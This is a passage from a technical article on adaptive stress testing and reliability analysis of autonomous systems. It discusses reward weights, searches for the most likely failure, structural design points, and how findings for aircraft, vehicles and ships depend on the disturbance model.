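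If the input set is bounded, a tester can still choose an R_E that works. Inside the square from −4 to 4, the log density varies by at most 16, so any R_E above 16 ranks every failure ahead of every safe run, whatever the miss distance. In this example, 13 is enough. A value between 1 and 13 ranks (2, 2) first but still ranks some failures below safe runs, as the last column of the table shows. This matters if the search stops early. With R_E = 10, a program that had tried only (1, 1) and (4, 4) would return the safe run, (1, 1), and report no failure.

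The threshold also depends on the units of the miss distance. In feet, the safe run at (1, 1) has a return of −7.6, and (2, 2) is the best run even with R_E = 0. In kilometres, the miss distance is close to zero everywhere, and R_E must exceed a threshold of nearly 4 for (2, 2) to be the best run. Copying the weights to a project whose simulator uses different units therefore changes the search.

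### Weights and formulas in published work

Later versions of AST set the reward for a failure to zero and penalize safe runs. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer subtract α + βf from the return of a run that ends safely, where α is a constant and f is an optional measure such as the distance between car and pedestrian. They argue that a large α gives even a very unlikely failure a higher return than a safe run. Adding α to every return recovers the earlier version, with α as R_E.

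They use α = 10,000 and β = 1,000 for a cart that balances a pole, and 100,000 and 10,000 for the crosswalk. The crosswalk weights are easily large enough. Each of the 50 steps has six disturbances, and if each stays within four standard deviations, the likelihood terms of a run add up to less than 500. For ACAS X, Koren and colleagues list an infinite α and no miss distance. An infinite penalty works as a definition, but a tree search that averages returns can't use it literally, since one safe run would make the average of its whole branch minus infinity.

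Koren and Kochenderfer also replace the log density in the crosswalk tests with minus the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its mean. With log densities, an AST run that fails early has fewer steps contributing to its total. A normal disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 contributes at most −0.92, so if a simulation has six of them per step and a run fails at step 36 of 50, the 14 steps it skips would have lowered the total by at least 77. In other units the log densities could be positive, and failing early could then lower the total. The Mahalanobis distance is zero at the mean in any units, so steps whose disturbances stay at their means add no penalty.

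The replacement has its own defect, because it adds up distances over several steps, while the log density of a normal disturbance falls with the square of its distance from the mean. Suppose that in the drift example the gust comes in one step and the sensor error in the next. The two distances add up to 4 everywhere on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4), including at (2, 2). All of these failures get the same return, although the density at (2, 2) is 55 times the density at (4, 0). Using half the squared distance would restore the right order.

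Testers who implement AST from the literature should also check the signs. The survey by Corso and colleagues minimizes a cost that equals log p at each step, which would favour the least likely disturbances. Koren and colleagues subtract a step penalty and recommend making it proportional to log p, which has the same effect. Their crosswalk weights are printed as negative numbers, and subtracting a negative penalty would reward safe runs. The surrounding text makes the intention clear in each case, so these look like slips in the notation, but a program that followed the formulas exactly would search for the wrong thing without raising an error.

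### A cost in two parts, and a penalty

Corso and colleagues describe two other ways to combine safety and likelihood. Both are costs, so lower is better. The first has two parts:

cost(x) = c(x) if the run is safe, and −p(x) if it fails.

Here c is a measure of safety such as robustness. Robustness is never negative for a safe run and −p is always negative, so any failure ranks ahead of any safe run, and the most likely failure ranks first. The objective therefore needs no weight to balance safety against probability. The Stanford AI Lab explainer calls this the ideal way to include probability.

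If the cost of a failure is −p, long runs such as the truck collisions would all have the same cost, because a computer rounds their densities to zero. Replacing −p with −log p doesn't work either. In the drift example, the failure at (2, 2) would have a cost of 5.84, which is higher than the cost of 4 for still air. The tester could subtract a large constant from the cost of every failure, but that constant would play the same role as R_E, and the tester would again have to decide how large to make it.

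A cleaner solution is to rank the runs. Failing runs rank above safe ones, safe runs are ordered by lowest robustness, and failing runs by highest log density. This is enough for an optimizer like CMA-ES, which uses only the order of the runs, but not for reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical return.

The other alternative is a penalty for unlikely disturbances:

cost(x) = c(x) − λp(x), where the tester chooses λ.

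Corso and colleagues say that this "may be easier to optimize", because the cost no longer switches from one formula to another at the edge of the failure region. However, it does not solve the constrained problem, and the drift example shows how far off its answer can be. When λ is below about 62, the lowest cost in the input set is inside the software fault, where the robustness of −6 outweighs the density term. When λ is higher, the lowest cost is close to still air. No value of λ gives (2, 2), because the density there is only 0.003, so the density term has almost no effect until λ is so large that calm runs have the lowest cost.

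Replacing p with log p helps. An optimizer that starts in still air and moves downhill then stops at (1/λ, 1/λ), which is (1, 1) for λ = 1, (2, 2) for λ = 0.5 and (4, 4) for λ = 0.25. A tester would have to know the answer already to choose 0.5, and even with that choice (2, 2) is only a local minimum, because the fault gives a lower value of the objective. A penalty trades severity against likelihood at a fixed rate, but the definition of the most likely failure involves no such trade.

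Lee and colleagues also modify the reward to compare two systems. Their differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators in parallel and rewards failures that occur in the system under test but not in a baseline. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system it replaces. This method handles the swerving car from the introduction differently from a disturbance model, because if no controller could have avoided the crash, both systems fail and the run gets no reward for the difference.

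### Finding a failure, then a likelier one

A tester can also keep robustness and likelihood apart and use them one after the other:

1. Minimize robustness until a run fails.
2. Propose a small change to its disturbances that raises the log density.
3. Simulate the changed run. If it still fails, continue from it. If not, discard it and propose another.
4. Stop when no proposal succeeds or the simulation budget runs out.

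The program needs no R_E or λ because it never compares a safe run with a failing one after step 1. When the disturbance model doesn't depend on the simulation's state, the program can calculate a proposal's log density without running the simulator. It then runs the simulator only on proposals that would be an improvement if they still failed.

Step 1 is ordinary falsification, which any falsification program can do. In a typical example, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses simulated annealing in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo to minimize robustness for models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter aircraft. Each search stops at the first negative robustness value. The experiments use requirements for which the same kind of search had found violations in 55 to 90 percent of 1,000 preliminary runs. In the other runs, a tester would have had no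 failure from which to start step 2.

In the drift example, suppose that step 1 returns the failure at (4, 0.3). The simplest way to make this failure likelier is to shrink both disturbances by the same factor, but this works only until about (3.7, 0.3), where the drift falls to the failure threshold of 4 metres. To go further, the program has to reduce the gust and increase the sensor error while keeping the drift at 4 metres or more. This takes it along the edge of the failure region to (2, 2), where the density is about 57 times that of the first failure. Proposals that change one input at a time would get stuck at the edge, so the program needs to change several at once.

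Where the search ends depends on where it begins. If step 1 happens to find the software fault, the search stops just inside (−3.5, −3.5), where any small change that makes the run likelier would leave the fault. That is the most likely way to trigger this fault, but not the most likely failure. Starting from several different counterexamples gives one likely example of each separate kind of failure, which may be more useful than finding only the most likely failure overall. However, the search can't rule out a likelier failure elsewhere.

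Adaptive stress testing (AST) has the same weakness. Koren and colleagues write that the most likely failure gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure, but they warn that AST can converge on a local optimum. If the search stops short of the true maximum, the bound is wrong.

### Random seeds and learned policies

Two search programs can use the same reward and the same disturbance model and still find different failures, because they may try different disturbances.

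Because Lee and colleagues' program has no access to ACAS X's internal memory, it controls the disturbances indirectly. At each step it chooses a seed, an input that determines the output of the simulator's random number generator. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from p, then returns the disturbance's density, the miss distance, and whether a failure occurred. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds from the start.

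The program organizes the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds that it has already tried. At a node, the program either draws a new seed or follows an existing one, and it picks the existing seed with the highest value of

average return + c × √(log N / n).

Here N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the program has followed that seed, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for seeds that the program has rarely followed. The number of seeds allowed at a node grows slowly with its visits, since otherwise the program would draw a new seed every time and never retry the old ones. When the program reaches a sequence that is not in the tree, it adds the sequence and picks random seeds until the run ends. The best run often comes from this random part, so the program stores it separately from the averages.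 The constant c has to suit the size of the returns. If the tester raises R_E from 10 to 10,000 and leaves c unchanged, the program will explore much less after its first failure.

Since every disturbance is drawn from p, strong gusts are as rare in the search as they would be in operation. If the drift example has a single step, the tree has no earlier steps to reuse, and the search amounts to random sampling. About 0.23 percent of draws cause a failure, so finding one takes about 430 runs on average. If the gust comes one step before the sensor error, the tree helps because the program can return to a strong gust and try many sensor errors after it. After a gust of 2.5 metres, 6.7 percent of sensor errors lead to a failure, compared with about 0.003 percent in still air.

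A learned policy can try a gust of eight standard deviations in its first hour, which a search over random seeds would in practice never produce. Koren and Kochenderfer train a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over the next disturbance, and training can move the mean of that distribution anywhere. In their earlier crosswalk tests, a learned policy found failures more efficiently than tree search did. Only the likelihood term favors ordinary disturbances, and at the crosswalk the penalty of 100,000 for a safe run is much larger than that term until most runs end in a collision.

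The newer network keeps a memory of the previous disturbances, so it doesn't need the simulator's internal state. A single network also covers a range of starting conditions, with the car 26 to 44 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 8 to 14 metres per second. With the older design, testers had to divide this range into pieces and train a separate policy for each.

Sitorus and colleagues describe what can happen when a policy has too much freedom. In earlier AST work on ships, an agent that set another vessel's accelerations at short intervals could make it steer continually towards the ship under test, in jerky paths that no real crew would follow. Their own method restricts the agent to choosing waypoints. The agent may choose a new waypoint only when the vessel reaches the last one, and each must take the vessel closer to its destination. An added reward term discourages abrupt changes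 of course. The restricted inputs and hand-made reward thus partly replace a disturbance model. The restrictions also made collisions harder to find. The previous version of the method found only near-collisions, and the new version lets the agent control several vessels at once.

The recent AST studies provide little evidence of how far the most likely failure of a complex system is from its worst violation. Sitorus and colleagues compare agents with and without memory, while Warner and colleagues compare AST on their truck with a method that samples many failures, not with a robustness search. A proper comparison would run AST and a robustness search on the same simulator, with the same input set and number of simulations, and report the robustness and log density of every failure found. With only one of these numbers, a reader can't tell whether a search did badly or had a different objective.

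### The design point in structural engineering

Structural engineers worked out the same idea decades before AST. They ask how likely the load on a beam or bridge is to exceed its strength when both are uncertain. The usual starting point is Hasofer and Lind's *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974), which covers how to measure reliability when several quantities are uncertain.

*Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) explains the modern form of the method. The engineer converts every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The design point is the point closest to the origin on the boundary between safety and failure. Its distance from the origin, called the reliability index, is a measure of safety. The design point has the highest probability density on the boundary, because the density of standard normal variables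 depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows.

In the drift example, a and b are already standard normal, and the boundary of the ordinary failures is the line a + b = 4. The point on this line closest to the origin is (2, 2). This design point is therefore the most likely failure, which is what AST looks for. The reliability index is its distance from calm conditions, √8 or about 2.83 standard deviations. If gusts were more variable than sensor errors, the design point would shift towards stronger gusts.

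The 1974 paper emphasizes that the result does not change when an engineer rewrites the failure criterion in an equivalent form. Robustness can change. Writing the drift requirement as (a + b)/4 < 1 lowers the robustness in still air from 4 to 1, but the boundary is the same line, so the design point is still (2, 2). In AST, the most likely failure does not depend on how the requirement is written, but the value of R_E that makes AST find it does, because the miss distance changes with the form of the requirement.

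The most probable failure in AST and the design point coincide exactly only for normal disturbances. AST maximizes the density of the disturbances in their original units, while the design point maximizes the density after conversion to standard normal variables. For normal disturbances, the conversion changes every density by the same factor, so the same failure has the highest density before and after. For a skewed disturbance, such as a wind speed with a long tail of strong gusts, the conversion stretches some parts of the range more than others, so the failure with the highest density can change.

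The reliability index also gives a quick estimate of the failure probability. The first-order reliability method replaces the boundary with a flat surface through the design point, so the estimate is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below minus the index. For the drift example that is 0.23 percent, which is almost exact because the boundary of the ordinary failures is already a straight line. The estimate leaves out the software fault, whose nearest point is 4.95 standard deviations from the origin. The fault adds only about 5 failures in 100 million runs, so an engineer who looked only at the probability would not notice that it was missing.

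## Testing how far the most likely failure depends on the disturbance model

In the drift example the most likely failure is (2, 2), a gust and a sensor error of 2 metres each. This answer depends on the unchecked assumption that gusts and sensor errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Koren and colleagues warn that AST "requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario", which testers rarely have. Testers therefore need to know which mistakes in a model change the failure that a search returns, and which change only the estimate of how often that failure happens.

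### The drift example under other assumptions

Suppose the gusts' standard deviation is halved to 0.5 and the sensor's stays at 1. Ordinary failures still begin where a + b = 4. For independent normal disturbances, the most likely point on that line splits the 4 metres in proportion to the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. The variances are now 0.25 and 1, so the gust supplies a fifth of the drift and the most likely failure moves to (0.8, 3.2). If instead the sensor's standard deviation is 0.5 and the gusts' stays at 1, the most likely failure moves to (3.2, 0.8).

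For the same aircraft, simulator and requirement, an engineer who receives (0.8, 3.2) will want a better sensor, while one who receives (3.2, 0.8) will look at how the controller handles wind.

Halving both standard deviations leaves the most likely failure at (2, 2) because their ratio is unchanged, but the failure probability drops from 0.23 percent to about 8 in a billion. A tester who made this error in scale would still find the most likely failure but would misestimate the failure probability by a factor of about 300,000.

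The most likely failure also depends on the shape of the distribution. Student's t distribution resembles the normal distribution in the middle but produces large values far more often, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom for both disturbances, the most likely failures are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Under the normal model, each extra metre of error lowers the log density more than the one before, so the most likely failure splits the drift equally between the two disturbances. Under the t distribution, once an error is already large, each extra metre lowers the log density less than the one before, so one large error and one small one are more likely than two moderate ones.

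Under the heavy-tailed model, the density at (3, 1) is only 4 percent higher than at (2, 2), and at (4, 0) it is still 71 percent of the maximum. Under the normal model, the density at (4, 0) is 55 times lower than at (2, 2). With heavy tails, the most likely failure is therefore one point on a nearly level ridge, and a search that stops slightly early could return almost any other point on it.

This t distribution also has a larger standard deviation than the normal one, about 1.73. If the tester shrinks it to a standard deviation of 1, the most likely failures become (3.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 3.73), which are even more lopsided. If the tester stretches it by a fifth instead, the most likely failure returns to (2, 2). So changing the overall scale doesn't move the most likely failure when disturbances are normal, but it can under other models.

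Finally, the two disturbances may have a common cause, such as a storm that both pushes the aircraft and disturbs its positioning signal. In the extreme case, the gust and the sensor error are always equal. The chance of an ordinary failure then rises tenfold, to 2.3 percent. The chance of triggering the hidden software fault, which needs both values below −3.5, rises from 5 in 100 million to 2.3 in 10,000, because it now takes one rare event instead of two.

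The table collects these results. The probabilities ignore the limits of the input set at −4 and 4.

| Disturbance model | Most likely failure | Failure probability | Chance of the software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, standard deviation 1 | (2, 2) | 2.3 in 1,000 | 5 in 100 million |
| Gust 0.5, sensor 1 | (0.8, 3.2) | 1.7 in 10,000 | practically zero |
| Gust 1, sensor 0.5 | (3.2, 0.8) | 1.7 in 10,000 | practically zero |
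| Both 0.5 | (2, 2) | 8 in a billion | practically zero |
| Both Student's t, three degrees of freedom | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 3.6 in 100 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Normal, gust always equal to sensor error | (2, 2) | 2.3 in 100 | 2.3 in 10,000 |

Correlation does not move the most likely failure here because the two standard deviations are equal, but it does when they differ. With a gust standard deviation of 0.5 and a sensor standard deviation of 1, the most likely failure is (1.14, 2.86) at a correlation of 0.5 and (0, 4), with no gust, at a correlation of −0.5.

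The limits of the input set matter little for the normal models, but they matter for the t distribution. About three fifths of the failures under the t distribution include an error above 4 metres, which the input set excludes. A tester who chose those limits for a normal model would therefore remove most of the failures that the heavy tails add.

The relative scale, tail shape and correlation of the disturbances largely determine which failure is most likely, and their overall scale determines how often it occurs.

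### The scale of measurement and the length of the run

Even with a perfect disturbance model, the tester's choice of variables can change which failure AST ranks as most likely, because AST compares failures by probability density, which depends on that choice.

A driver's reaction time might be modeled as lognormal, with a median of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose a car can fail in two ways. In failure A, the driver takes 4 seconds to react and the sensor has no error. In failure B, the driver takes 1 second and the sensor is off by 2.5 standard deviations. If the disturbance is the logarithm of the reaction time, A has about 1.6 times the density of B. If the disturbance is the reaction time in seconds, B has about 2.5 times the density of A.

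Both versions give the same probability to every range of reaction times, but their densities differ because density is probability per unit and the units differ. A tenth of a second covers about a quarter as much of the logarithmic scale at 4 seconds as at 1 second, so switching from logarithms to seconds divides the density at 4 seconds by 4 relative to the density at 1 second. The failure probability does not change, because it is a total of probabilities, which do not depend on the units.

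Structural engineers choose a scale by convention, converting all variables to standard normal ones. This makes results comparable, but it doesn't make that scale more correct than another. Breitung notes in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that engineers can also approximate the failure probability in the original units, around the point of highest likelihood. Testers should at least state which scale they used and check whether the most likely failure stays the same on another reasonable scale.

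Run length causes a similar problem, because even a step with no disturbance changes the total log density. Each such step adds −0.92 when the standard deviation is 1, which favours short failures, and +1.38 when it is 0.1, which favours long ones.

For example, a position sensor might have errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. One failure takes 10 steps and needs three errors of 20 centimetres. Another takes 15 steps and needs two such errors. In both, all other errors are zero.

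| Failure | Total in decimetres | Total in metres | Total after subtracting a quiet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, three errors | −15.2 | 7.8 | −6 |
| 15 steps, two errors | −17.8 | 16.8 | −4 |

The three-error failure is more likely when the errors are measured in decimetres, but the two-error failure is more likely when they are measured in metres. The last column removes this effect of the unit by subtracting the log density of an undisturbed run of the same length. The two-error failure then ranks higher in any unit, as a tester would expect if the undisturbed steps don't matter. For normal disturbances, this correction is the same as replacing the log density with minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance.

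This effect appears in the truck tests by Warner and colleagues. The standard deviation of their sensor errors grows with the distance to the other vehicle, so a step with no error adds −0.92 to a run's total when that vehicle is 50 metres ahead in the same lane and −0.41 when it is 10 metres ahead. A run in which the vehicle stays close therefore scores better even if its sensor errors are no more typical. Warner and colleagues also point out that their totals for safe random runs cover the whole simulation, while those for collisions stop at impact. Comparing the two doesn't show that the collisions are as likely as ordinary driving.

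### Where the numbers come from

Disturbance models come from recorded data, expert judgement or a written specification, and a single simulator often mixes these sources. In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues used the radar-based model only for the pilots' ordinary commands. They took the pilots' response to instructions from international standards, which assume perfect compliance after a five-second delay, or three seconds for later instructions. They chose the starting positions for three-aircraft encounters themselves, and they assumed noise-free sensors.

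That last assumption is also part of the disturbance model. Leaving a disturbance out of the simulator is equivalent to giving it a standard deviation of zero, so a search will never attribute a failure to it. By the rule for the drift example, the remaining disturbances take on its share of every failure. Radar data can show how often pilots turn or climb, but it contains few examples of the extreme behaviour that failures depend on, so the model's tails come mostly from the type of distribution the modellers fitted.

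Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the specification behind their noise model produces errors no larger than the model's, so its safety should be "as good or better". The argument is attractive because it links the results to a requirement that suppliers have to meet, so the results apply to more than one sensor. But it depends on several conditions that a specification may not guarantee.

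First, a bound on the spread of each error may limit the failure probability, but the particular failure that AST returns depends on the ratios between the spreads. In the truck model, errors along the road have about five times the spread of errors across it when the other vehicle is near. A real sensor's errors might have a spread well below the specified value in one direction and close to it in the other. Its most likely failure would then differ from the one in the simulation, just as the most likely failure changed from (2, 2) to (0.8, 3.2) in the earlier example.

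The bound can also fail when errors have heavy tails. A sensor with t-distributed errors can meet a specification that limits only the standard deviation. If those errors have three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as normally distributed errors, they exceed four standard deviations about 100 times as often.

Errors that persist over time are a more common difficulty. The truck model scores each step separately, which treats the errors at different steps as independent once the distance is known. Suppose a truck averages 25 successive readings, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and is at least 1 metre too high about 3 times in 10 million. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, which falls by a factor of 0.9 with each further step, the average has a standard deviation of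 0.7 metres and is at least 1 metre too high about 8 percent of the time. Checking each reading on its own would not distinguish the two cases, because the standard deviation at every step is 1 metre in both.

The independence assumption also affects which failure the search finds. A steady offset of one standard deviation over 25 steps lowers the log density by 12.5, while a single error of four standard deviations lowers it by only 8. AST will therefore rank the single large error as more likely. If the sensor's offset were in fact constant, the steady error would lower the log density by only 0.5 and would be much more likely than the single large error.

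The argument also depends on more noise always causing more failures, which some safety features prevent. For example, a truck might slow down as soon as a position reading is more than 1 metre off, and crash only if 24 readings in a row are within 1 metre and the next is at least 2 metres too high. With a sensor exactly at the specification, which has a standard deviation of 1 metre, this happens about 2.4 times in a million. With a better sensor, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, it happens about 39 times in a million. The noisier sensor nearly always triggers the slowdown before the dangerous error occurs.

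Structural engineers have found a related effect. Sorensen and Enevoldsen (1993), in *Sensitivity Weaknesses in Application of Some Statistical Distributions in 1st-Order Reliability Methods*, report examples in which the reliability index rises when the standard deviation of an input increases and its mean stays fixed, which they call unfortunate. A skewed load can cause this. For a lognormal load with a mean of 10, the chance of exceeding 15 is 18.4 percent at a standard deviation of 11 and 16.8 percent at 21. The wider distribution includes a few very large loads, so it needs many smaller ones to keep the mean at 10.

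The truck results may still be right, since more noise probably does lead to more collisions for a controller that simply reacts to the position it perceives. A tester can check by repeating the random runs or the search with half the noise, and by adding errors that persist over time. Warner and colleagues note that their results are only as general as the noise model is accurate, and that they did not study the gap between simulation and reality.

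### What the aircraft tests found

The ACAS X study is a good test of how model errors show up in practice, because Lee and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and discussed them with the development team. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In several groups of failures, the engineers recognized behaviour that the model had made too likely.

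One group consisted of sudden manoeuvres. Two aircraft approach each other in level flight at different altitudes, and one accelerates vertically towards the other just before they pass, leaving no time for an instruction. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than the model predicts, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it issues an instruction, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is less likely to make such a blunder. The simulator left out this effect. In AST notation, it should have made the density p(x | s) of a sudden climb depend on whether the pilot had received an alert.

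A designer could respond to these failures by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but this would also increase the number of alerts in ordinary flight. Overestimating how often pilots blunder would therefore encourage the designer to build a system that interrupts pilots too often.

In another group, the pilot receives an instruction, manoeuvres in the opposite direction until the response delay ends, and then complies. Real pilots do not normally fly like this. The simulated ones do because they follow the radar-based model until the delay ends. That model describes how pilots fly when they have no instruction, so it does not make a climb less likely after an instruction to descend. ACAS X still resolved most of these encounters, and usually only a very aggressive manoeuvre against the instruction caused a near-collision.

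The density of a run also leaves out how likely its starting positions are, because the program fixes them before the search begins. In one encounter from the comparison with the older system TCAS, the aircraft start out heading away from each other but turning towards each other. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether or how the aircraft could have reached those positions. A run can therefore have a fairly high density even if aircraft would never be in its starting positions.

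The densities also agreed poorly with the engineers' judgement. The highest density Lee and colleagues report is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, for an encounter in which one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. The lowest is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. The engineers judged both encounters to be rare in operation, but the densities differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, although densities are not comparable between encounters.

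The most valuable finding came from encounters between three aircraft, which had the least realistic starting positions. The testers placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle and pointed them at its centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. They drew speeds and altitudes uniformly from chosen ranges. The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, but this rate reflects the arrangement and does not estimate the rate in real traffic.

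In some of these failures, all three aircraft received the same instruction and followed it at the same climb rate, so they kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the systems coordinate in pairs, each telling the other which direction to avoid. With three aircraft, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others go around it, but in the encounters the search found, all three received contradictory messages. The development team already knew of the problem, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

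This flaw was real even though the traffic model was artificial, because it follows from the coordination rules and not from any assumption about how pilots fly. Only its frequency depends on the traffic model, and the circle of aircraft can't be used to estimate that frequency.

### The sensitivity of the tails

Reliability engineers have known this problem for decades as tail sensitivity. Failures depend on extreme values, which are the part of a distribution that is hardest to estimate from data. Notes on wind turbine design from IEA Wind (2001) call the effect "well known" and classify it as model uncertainty, which comes from the choice of model rather than from natural variation.

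In the drift example, suppose the gust and the sensor error both follow normal distributions, or both follow t distributions with three degrees of freedom, in each case with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the limit at 4 metres, the failure probability is 0.23 percent under the normal model and 0.75 percent under the t model, which differ by a factor of about 3. If the engineers improve the aircraft so that it tolerates 8 metres of drift, the probabilities fall to 8 in a billion and 9 in 10,000, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The safer the system, the more its estimated failure probability depends on the tails of the disturbance model.

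Data may not settle which model is right. In 100 sensor readings, the normal model predicts about 4.6 errors beyond two standard deviations and the t distribution about 4.1. Beyond four standard deviations, the predictions are 0.006 and 0.6. Most samples of that size would be compatible with either model. In 10,000 independent readings, the t distribution predicts about 62 errors beyond four standard deviations and the normal model fewer than one, so the difference would be obvious. Testers can often collect that many sensor readings, but not that many emergency reactions from pilots.

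In *Structural Reliability Methods*, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) describe how to check a probability when nobody can repeat the event. In their example, a physicist examines a series of lopsided dice, each with a different shape and thrown only once, and states the probability that each throw showed a six. After many dice, the share of sixes should be close to the average of the stated probabilities, with a typical gap of at most 1/(2√n) after n dice. If a larger gap persists, the physicist has to revise the method. A tester can check a disturbance model the same way by recording its predictions for moderately unusual events, such as a driver braking hard, across many different situations. This can expose a bad model, but it provides little evidence about events too rare to appear in the record.

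Structural engineers address this problem partly by convention. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, says that engineers should calculate failure probabilities from standardized types of distribution. They may use another type in special situations if they test it against representative observations. The code also calls for methods that can show how sensitive the result is to the uncertain parameters. Standardized distributions allow a fair comparison of two bridges because both calculations contain the same error in the tails, but they do not make either probability accurate. The AST studies described here had no equivalent convention, and each team chose its own disturbance model.

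Two disturbance models that give the same failure probability can still give different representative failures. Broccardo and Royset compare two models of the load on a structure, one with a heavier tail, and adjust them until both give a failure probability of 2.45 in 10,000. They then calculate a representative failure for each, which lies inside the failure region rather than on its edge. Its distance from normal conditions is 3.77 standard deviations for the heavier tail and 3.75 for the lighter one. The difference is small here because both models give the same failure probability. Two models fitted to the same everyday data can differ much more.

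### Testing against a set of models

A tester who doesn't trust a single model can use a set of them. The simplest version, an imprecise model, gives each parameter a range. If the standard deviations of the gust and the sensor error can each range from 0.5 to 1, the failure probability in the drift example is between 8 in a billion and 2.3 in 1,000, and the most likely failure is between (0.8, 3.2) and (3.2, 0.8).

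Distributionally robust methods instead take the set of all distributions within some distance δ of the assumed one, whatever their shape, and calculate the highest failure probability in that set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) does this with the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions were piles of sand, the distance between them would be the smallest root-mean-square distance the sand could travel in turning one pile into the other.

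The worst distribution in the set moves the runs that almost fail just over the edge, starting with the closest, until it has used up its allowance δ. Ahn and colleagues use a known result to turn this into a simple calculation. The worst-case failure probability equals the probability, under the original model, of landing within some distance u of the failure region. The program finds u by solving

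E[d² ; d ≤ u] = δ²

where d is the distance from a random run to the failure region, and the left side averages d² while counting only the runs with d no greater than u.

In the drift example, an allowance of 1 centimetre raises the probability of an ordinary failure from 0.23 percent to about 0.55 percent, and an allowance of 10 centimetres raises it to 2.7 percent. With the model unchanged, counting every drift above 2.7 metres as a failure would also give 2.7 percent.

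For rarer failures the effect is much stronger. If the aircraft tolerates a drift of 8 metres, an allowance of 10 centimetres raises the failure probability from 8 in a billion to about 1.7 in 1,000. Ahn and colleagues prove that, in general, as the distance r to the failure region grows, the probability under the normal model shrinks exponentially, while the worst-case probability shrinks no faster than about δ²/r². So for a sufficiently safe system, even a very small allowance affects the worst-case probability more than the normal model does.

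Their sampling method estimates the worst-case probability efficiently. One of its inputs is the distance to the nearest failure, which a search for the most likely failure can supply. Its guarantees cover only a normal model and a convex failure region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The drift example with its software fault has two separate failure regions, so the guarantees don't cover it, and they probably don't cover many real systems either.

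The most likely failure itself has no matching worst case. However small δ is, the set includes models that put a tiny amount of probability in a very narrow spike on any chosen failure, and the density at the spike can be arbitrarily high. Robust methods of this kind can therefore bound how often a system fails, but they can't identify the most likely failure. To do that, the tester has to restrict the shape of the model, as the imprecise version does.

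The results also depend on δ, the size of the set of distributions, and controller designers have tried several ways to choose it. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) builds its sets for the surroundings from a limited number of samples. For the vehicle itself, an adaptive controller calculates a bound on the distance between the assumed and the true distribution while the vehicle is moving. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) varies δ in simulations of a simple steered vehicle over 25 random starting states. It also applies its safety filter to a racing car and to an F-16 in a narrow canyon.

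*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a sample of disturbances instead of assuming a distribution. In simulations with heavy-tailed noise, including Student's t, the rate of safety-limit violations came slightly closer to the permitted rate. These methods produce controllers that withstand an uncertain model. Testers can reuse the sets, but would still need a search to find the failures.

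### Checks a tester can run

The check that takes the least computation needs no new simulations. Changing the disturbance model does not change the simulator's output for a given sequence of disturbances, so saved failures remain failures and the tester only has to recalculate their densities. Suppose a search of the drift example saved (2, 2), (0.8, 3.2) and (3.2, 0.8). Under the original model, (2, 2) is the most likely, with about 4 times the density of each of the others. With a gust standard deviation of 0.5, (0.8, 3.2) has about 37 times the density of (2, 2) and about 1.8 million times that of (3.2, 0.8).

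This works only if the program saves every failure it finds, because it would otherwise have discarded (0.8, 3.2). The program must also save the disturbances themselves. A search that controls the simulator through random seeds, as the ACAS X search did, may save only the seeds, and the same seeds produce different disturbances under a new model.

The tester can reweight random runs in the same way to estimate the new failure probability. Each failing run's weight is its density under the new model divided by its density under the old one. The estimate is reliable when the new model is narrower than the old one, but unreliable when the new model has heavier tails. If the tester switches from the normal model to the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a run at (2, 2) gets a weight of 1.6, one at (4, 0) gets 63, and one at (4, 4) gets about 4,700. The estimate then depends mostly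 on a few extreme runs, and a small sample probably contains none of them.

Reweighting cannot discover failures that the first search never reached, so the tester should also repeat the search under a few different models. The drift example suggests halving and doubling the spread of each disturbance in turn, replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones of the same standard deviation, letting errors persist from step to step, and letting one cause drive several disturbances. Each new search can start from the saved failures. If the same failure is most likely under every model, the tester can report it with some confidence. If the most likely failure changes, as it does between the gust and the sensor, the report should include both failures and the assumption that determines which is more likely.

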